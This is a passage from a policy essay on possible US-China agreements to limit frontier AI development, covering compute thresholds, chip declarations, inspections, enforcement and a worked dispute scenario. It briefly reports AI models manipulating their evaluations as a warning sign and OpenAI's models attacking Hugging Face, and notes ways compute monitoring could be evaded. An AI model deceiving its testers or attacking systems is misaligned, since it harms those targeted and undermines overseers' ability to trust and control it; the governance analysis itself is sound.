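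Suspicion might also fall unevenly. Jia and colleagues found that the NIH investigations did more harm to Asian scientists than to others with similar ties to China. If an AI agreement led each country to watch its foreign-born researchers most closely, it would drive away many of the people best able to work with the other side. Officials could reduce this danger by choosing whom to interview based on their work rather than their birthplace.

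A good deal of safety research could continue under a ban. Scher and colleagues want to keep today's AI systems available and allow small training runs without approval, so researchers could still look for flaws in existing models, study how they work internally and test new ideas on small ones. The difficult cases are methods that make a model both safer and more useful. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. This helps the model refuse harmful requests, but also makes it a better product. A strict ban might have stopped this work, but under looser rules developers could describe almost any improvement as safety research.

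Another difficulty is that published research on verification could help a cheater. Computer security researchers often handle this problem by reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after the maker has had time to fix it. An agreement could require the same, provided both governments were warned at the same time. Otherwise each might suspect the other of keeping useful flaws to itself.

Unclear rules would stop more research than the ban is meant to stop. Suppose a safety project is worth 10 points to a scientist, who sees a 5% chance that officials will later call it a violation. If the scientist would then lose 300 points, perhaps because the ruling would end a career, the expected loss is 15 points and the project isn't worth starting, even though it is very probably legal. Now suppose the scientist can get a binding answer in advance, but the delay means a loss of 2 points. The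 project is then worth about 7.5 points on average, because the scientist loses only those 2 points if the answer is no. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning may help explain why so many American scientists avoided China when so few faced an investigation.

Scientists can challenge restrictions on publishing, as they did in a dispute over bird flu research. In late 2011 an American advisory board asked two teams to leave important details out of papers on how the virus could spread between mammals. The teams revised their papers and explained their work, and in March 2012 the board supported publishing both, one of them by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government had separately required one team's leader, Ron Fouchier, to get an export licence before publishing. Fouchier got the licence but challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeals court set that ruling aside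 in 2015 without deciding whether publishing a paper counts as an export.

The board's process worked better for the scientists, mainly because they could talk to people who understood the research and persuade them. It took only a few months, while the courts took years and left the main question open. An AI agreement could have a similar panel, with experts from both countries and from other countries that both trust. The panel would need to give written reasons and meet a deadline. Under the proposed American grant rule, by contrast, agencies would not have to explain in detail why they had ended a grant.

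International agreements usually let only governments complain, but a government might not want to defend a scientist's borderline project if its rival could take this as a sign of cheating. Scientists should therefore be able to go to the panel themselves, in confidence. The panel would also have to protect their ideas, because a researcher who had to describe a new method to a rival's experts might decide not to go to the panel.

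## How proposed AI agreements combine rules, inspections and threats

A panel to hear scientists' complaints would be a small part of any agreement on AI research. The agreement would also need inspectors, limits on computing and some response to cheating. Researchers and campaigners have suggested several ways to combine these parts.

The most complete proposal is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, which would ban large training runs and research towards superintelligence. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group Control AI, would prohibit superintelligence for about 20 years and rely on strong national regulators. A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence builds on MAIM by putting most advanced chips under an international organisation and giving member states the power to switch them off. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other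 on AI* (Wagman, 2026) suggests a narrower pact in which agreed warning signs would trigger a slowdown or pause.

| | Scher and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* | Multi-sovereign deterrence | Wagman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it limits** | Training runs, large groups of chips and some research | Superintelligence, AI that improves other AI, and large models without a licence | Advanced AI work outside shared facilities | Specified development steps, once warning signs appear |
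| **Who inspects** | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | National regulators, under a treaty | An international organisation and its member states | Evaluators inside companies could supply part of the evidence |
| **What follows a violation** | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, and finally sabotage or force | Shutdowns, loss of licences and prosecution | Loss of AI models, then of chips, and in extreme cases a military strike | A cost high enough to make compliance the better choice |
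| **What compliant members gain** | Supervised use of AI chips | Later, a part in joint work on safe AI | Shared AI models and a quota of computing power | Confidence that the rival is also holding back |
| **How a member leaves** | With a year's notice, after giving up its large groups of chips | The plan takes up national defection only in a later phase | It can keep its chips only at the risk of off-switches or a strike | Each side stays only while it believes the other is holding back |

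### Limits on training runs and chips

Scher and colleagues propose limits on AI training runs based on the number of arithmetic operations each run takes. Anyone could carry out a run of fewer than 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs would be illegal.

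The ceiling is deliberately low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations as the ceiling allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They also want a margin for better methods, which have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years a run just under the ceiling could produce a model that would originally have required nine times the permitted operations.

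The limit is useful only if inspectors know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would have to declare every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. Any group not already in a monitored data centre would have to be moved into one by the same deadline. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they were.

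The time a group of chips needs to break the rules depends heavily on its size:

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours |

Occasional visits would therefore be almost useless at the largest sites, and the draft requires continuous monitoring there. Small groups of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect finding fewer than 100 to be very difficult. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

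If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This rule is expensive, but it would let the agreement begin with today's immature verification methods. It would also give every member a commercial reason to improve those methods, since each improvement would let some chips be switched back on. The agreement would gather chips together partly so that other members could disable them more easily.

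### Limits on research

The draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Governments would monitor the less dangerous part of this work and prohibit the rest. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research, even if it took place in another country. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

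Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. That is few enough for governments to keep track of many of them, although about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. American and Chinese auditors could also work inside organisations whose projects came close to being prohibited. Where the rules were unclear, scientists could ask the technical body whether a project was legal, but the draft sets no deadline for an answer.

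### Violations and withdrawal

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee the agreement and act only by consensus. Neither government would be likely to join a council that could outvote it. But the consensus rule would also let each government block an inspection of itself, which no single member can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The veto would matter most when one government suspected the other of running a secret site, because routine monitoring covers only declared ones. The draft partly compensates by letting both governments use their own intelligence agencies and offering asylum to whistleblowers.

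If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, a state would first have to try other measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to say publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

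Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats unstated. They prefer to state this one because deterrence is central to the design and because a written threat can include protections against misuse. The stated conditions for stopping an attack address part of the assurance problem, since a country would know how to end it.

The weakness is that the council's milder measures need the consent of both the United States and China, but a state can use force without the council's approval, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. The UN Security Council offers little help because both countries have vetoes there too. If one of them blocked the agreed process, the other would be left with force or penalties it could have imposed without any agreement, such as trade restrictions.

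The draft also presumes that unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence, so a company that miscounted its operations could make its country look like a threat to everyone's survival. It would be safer to let the accused government rebut the presumption before anyone could act on it.

The draft agreement has no end date, although members would review it every three years. A member could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to disable or hand over its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. It would still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. Without these conditions, a state could build up its AI industry as a member and then leave to race to build superintelligence. But Fearon's argument about lasting agreements would predict that a government will bargain very hard before joining if it can't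 leave without losing its AI industry.

### Entering by stages

Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not ready to sign this agreement, and they describe one hypothetical path towards it. The American and Chinese leaders would first issue a joint declaration, which would include a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. The two countries would also start tracking chips and publishing limited information about them.

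In the next stage, governments would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, including the locations of their data centres, and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify them only after this stage. The full agreement would follow, and governments would use the extra time it gave them to work on making superintelligence safe.

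The early steps are what diplomats call confidence-building measures. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that these measures reduce danger through openness and cooperation, without agreed limits. They suggest that confidence-building could start now, but that it may be too early for AI arms control because countries are still deciding what role AI should play in their national security.

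The United States and China have taken a few of these steps out of order. Their incident channel resembles part of the second stage, and the Shenzhen understanding on military AI is a little like the opening declaration. Neither government has promised to reveal its data centres or announce its training runs.

Starting small lets each side find out whether the other keeps its word while little is at stake. But the early stages don't oblige a government to accept limits later, and with each year of delay, chips spread and training methods improve. A government that expects limits in five years also has a reason to hide chips now. Recording chip sales from the beginning would make hiding them harder, even if inspections were still years away.

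### Whether pressure brings outsiders in

An agreement among some countries would fail if another country built superintelligence. MIRI, the institute behind the draft, proposes both rewards and penalties to bring outsiders in. Members could use supervised AI chips, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Members would not sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries that stayed out, and might also refuse to import their AI services. Those countries would have trouble replacing their chips as they wore out. The draft authorizes force even against countries that never signed.

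Denying chips to countries outside an agreement could be very effective. The Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the leading AI processors. If the Dutch and Taiwanese governments took part along with the United States and China, an outsider would struggle to build its own chip industry.

Pressure lowers the value of staying out of an agreement without raising the value of joining. Suppose joining is worth 6 points to a country, while staying out is worth 10 because its companies can ignore the rules. Sanctions that take away 6 points reduce the value of staying out to 4, so the country joins. A country that could make its own chips might lose only 3 points, which would leave staying out worth 7, so it would still stay out.

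Now suppose the first country sees a one-in-five chance that it will later want to leave, in which case it would lose 30 points by surrendering its chips. The value of joining falls from 6 to 0, and the country stays out despite the sanctions. The numbers are invented, but the draft does contain both penalties for outsiders, which would push countries to join, and conditions for leaving, which would discourage them from joining.

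Pressure can also make countries join reluctantly, and the other members may then watch them more closely. MIRI points to North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that seek dangerous technology. But sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites left inspectors knowing less than before.

Rewards address countries' reasons for hesitating better than threats do. MIRI expects small countries to worry about the cost of monitoring, and companies to lobby against joining if foreign competitors can ignore the rules. Sharing costs would address the first concern. Import bans would address the second by protecting companies inside the agreement from those competitors, and members could impose them without threatening an attack. Threats seem more useful against the few countries determined to race. But they can't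 bring in the founders, the United States and China, because no coalition could cut the United States off from AI chips, and Washington already restricts China's supply. Both would have to join because they preferred mutual restraint.

### National regulators and *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators that can stop training runs, cancel licences and break up companies. These regulators are supposed to be adequately independent of politicians. A critique based on China's political economy argues that such independence is unrealistic there, because Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and rarely have the power to resist it.

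Local officials could be an even bigger obstacle. Their careers depend partly on economic growth, so they may protect a successful local AI company from inspectors sent by Beijing. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, some local governments similarly under-reported emissions and switched off monitors until the central government sent its own teams. Companies might also avoid needing a licence by training several models below the threshold and then combining them.

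The critique calls for competence and outside checks instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry is a precedent, since IAEA inspectors work there alongside agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. Central inspection teams could help in the same way, but they would not protect the agreement if the central government decided to cheat. Cheating might become more tempting as China learned to make its own advanced chips and had less to lose from sanctions.

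The Chinese government would have similar doubts about American regulators, so an agreement between the two countries needs foreign inspectors at the data centres. Scher and colleagues include such inspectors in their proposal.

### Brakes instead of a speed limit

Wagman, who led a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, thinks governments should negotiate when AI development has to slow down, not how fast it may go. She assumes that the United States and China will keep distrusting each other and disagreeing about surveillance, censorship and military AI. But neither country benefits if someone loses control of a system that can copy itself or build its own successors.

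The two countries would therefore agree in advance on signs that such a system was getting close, such as AI doing much more research on its own, models trying to manipulate their tests, or a sudden rise in computing use. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards were improving, developers would slow or pause specified work. Verification could be imperfect, as long as the risk and consequences of cheating made compliance the better choice.

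An agreement to pause if warning signs appear should be easier to sign than a ban. An official who thinks the danger is exaggerated doesn't expect the signs to appear, so the promise seems like a small concession. The difficulty comes later, when the two sides have to agree that a sign has appeared.

METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic, for example, was too uncertain to settle whether progress had doubled. If an agreement had required a pause at that point, two governments could reasonably have disagreed about whether to pause. The number of computing operations is a cruder measure of danger, but inspectors can check it much more easily. Negotiators could use warning signs to decide when a limit on operations takes effect, and then use the limit to judge whether each side is complying.

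### Preparing before any agreement exists

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives and came from Google DeepMind and Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

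A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own model training because of the incident. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to protect itself.

The letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow down if necessary but did not commit to doing so, so a company could support the letter while racing as fast as before. Still, a company that expected to gain from racing whatever its rivals did would have little use for tools to coordinate a slowdown. The endorsements are therefore modest evidence that some people in the industry see a trust dilemma.

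The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to turn the request into policy with a plan of 23 recommendations, many of them meant to be useful even if the dangers turn out to be small. IFP interprets pacing as a conditional promise. Experts would first decide which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and at what point. If a developer passed that point, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research into safety work or into making existing AI more widely available. One possible trigger is an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method.

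Much of the plan concerns verification. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side. Few of them can test their ideas on real equipment, because a single rack of advanced AI hardware can cost more than $3 million. IFP wants the US government and AI companies to form a consortium that would share hardware and build a data centre designed for outside checks. It warns that without better verification methods, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, and "pacing" AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

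IFP proposes a contest in which each team would run a small group of chips and sign mock agreements with the others, for example to use existing models but not train new ones. Organisers would pay teams that broke an agreement without getting caught, and teams that proved a rival had cheated. IFP accepts that contestants could not match a hostile intelligence service, but governments would at least learn about many weaknesses before they depended on the equipment.

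IFP's plan could make an agreement harder to reach because it puts speed ahead of involving foreign governments early, though IFP recognises that they may distrust verification tools developed with the US government. This could save a year at first, but the time could be lost again if Chinese engineers insisted on taking all the tools apart before accepting them. The plan does suggest using the US-China dialogue to discuss which tools each side would use, and inviting some Chinese engineers to the contest would be an easy way to go further.

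The plan would also tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and leads by about eight months, and that tougher policies might extend the lead to more than two years. A longer lead would let American companies slow down without falling behind and give Washington more leverage in talks. Chinese leaders could see the same measures as an attempt to get far ahead and then lock in the lead.

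### An unexplained burst of computing under two designs

Suppose inspectors find that 10,000 H100s in a declared American data centre ran at full power for three days, although the owner had reported only light use of existing models. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, the chips could have carried out about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the maximum allowed for a training run. In fact, an American intelligence agency had trained nothing and was using an existing model to search foreign messages, but the US government does not want to explain this to the Chinese government.

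The table follows the dispute under the draft agreement and under the multi-sovereign proposal. Times marked with an asterisk are assumptions.

| Stage | Scher and colleagues | Multi-sovereign deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| **Discovery** | Day 0: the technical body passes all its data to Washington and Beijing | Day 0: the international organisation sees the data and informs its members* |
| **First response** | By day 5: the United States has to explain, after acknowledging the complaint within 36 hours | Day 1*: the organisation cuts the site's access to its best models |
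| **Decision** | Day 7*: the United States and China decide whether to order a challenge inspection | Day 3*: about 30% of the members can vote to switch off the chips |
| **Examination** | Day 8: inspectors enter. Day 11*: they report | Day 6*: the organisation's staff report |
| **If the dispute continues** | Trade penalties, then possibly force by either government | Loss of more chips, then possibly a strike by one member |

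Under the draft agreement, the best chance to calm the dispute comes in the first five days. The draft requires the technical body to give both governments everything it learns, so the United States cannot show the body its records in confidence and let it report that no training took place. The United States has to either reveal the spying or refuse to explain.

If Washington refuses and then blocks the inspection, Beijing knows only that an illegal training run may have taken place. The presumption about superintelligence then gives Beijing a legal argument for sabotage. American officials would know that the accusation was false, and would probably see an attack as aggression whatever they had promised about retaliation.

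Washington could reduce the pressure by switching off the chips during the talks. Assuming an H100 rents for $3 an hour, ten days without 10,000 of them would cost about $7 million. The shutdown would not show what had happened in the original three days, but Beijing would no longer have to worry that training was continuing. The technical body can order a shutdown when it can't verify what chips are doing, but either government can veto the order.

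Under the multi-sovereign proposal, the United States has no veto. If the organisation had 20 members with equal votes, six of them could shut down the chips by day 3. Members could stop the work without attacking the site, and could easily reverse a mistake. But six unfriendly governments could also use the alarm as an excuse to disrupt an American project, and Washington might respond by disconnecting the switches. Disconnecting them would look like the start of a secret race, even if it was only meant to protect the agency's work.

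The spying would also be harder to keep secret. The organisation would monitor how members use AI and approve only certain uses, so its staff would probably discover it. An operation that was legal under the draft agreement could be a violation under this arrangement, and a false alarm about training might lead to a dispute about espionage.

Negotiators could combine the better parts of the two designs. An unexplained burst of computing would trigger a short shutdown that no government could veto. A neutral team would then examine the records and tell both sides only whether the chips had trained a model. The United States would lose a few days of computing but keep its secret, and China would get an answer in about a week. But this check would probably need a neutral data centre, which engineers have not yet built.
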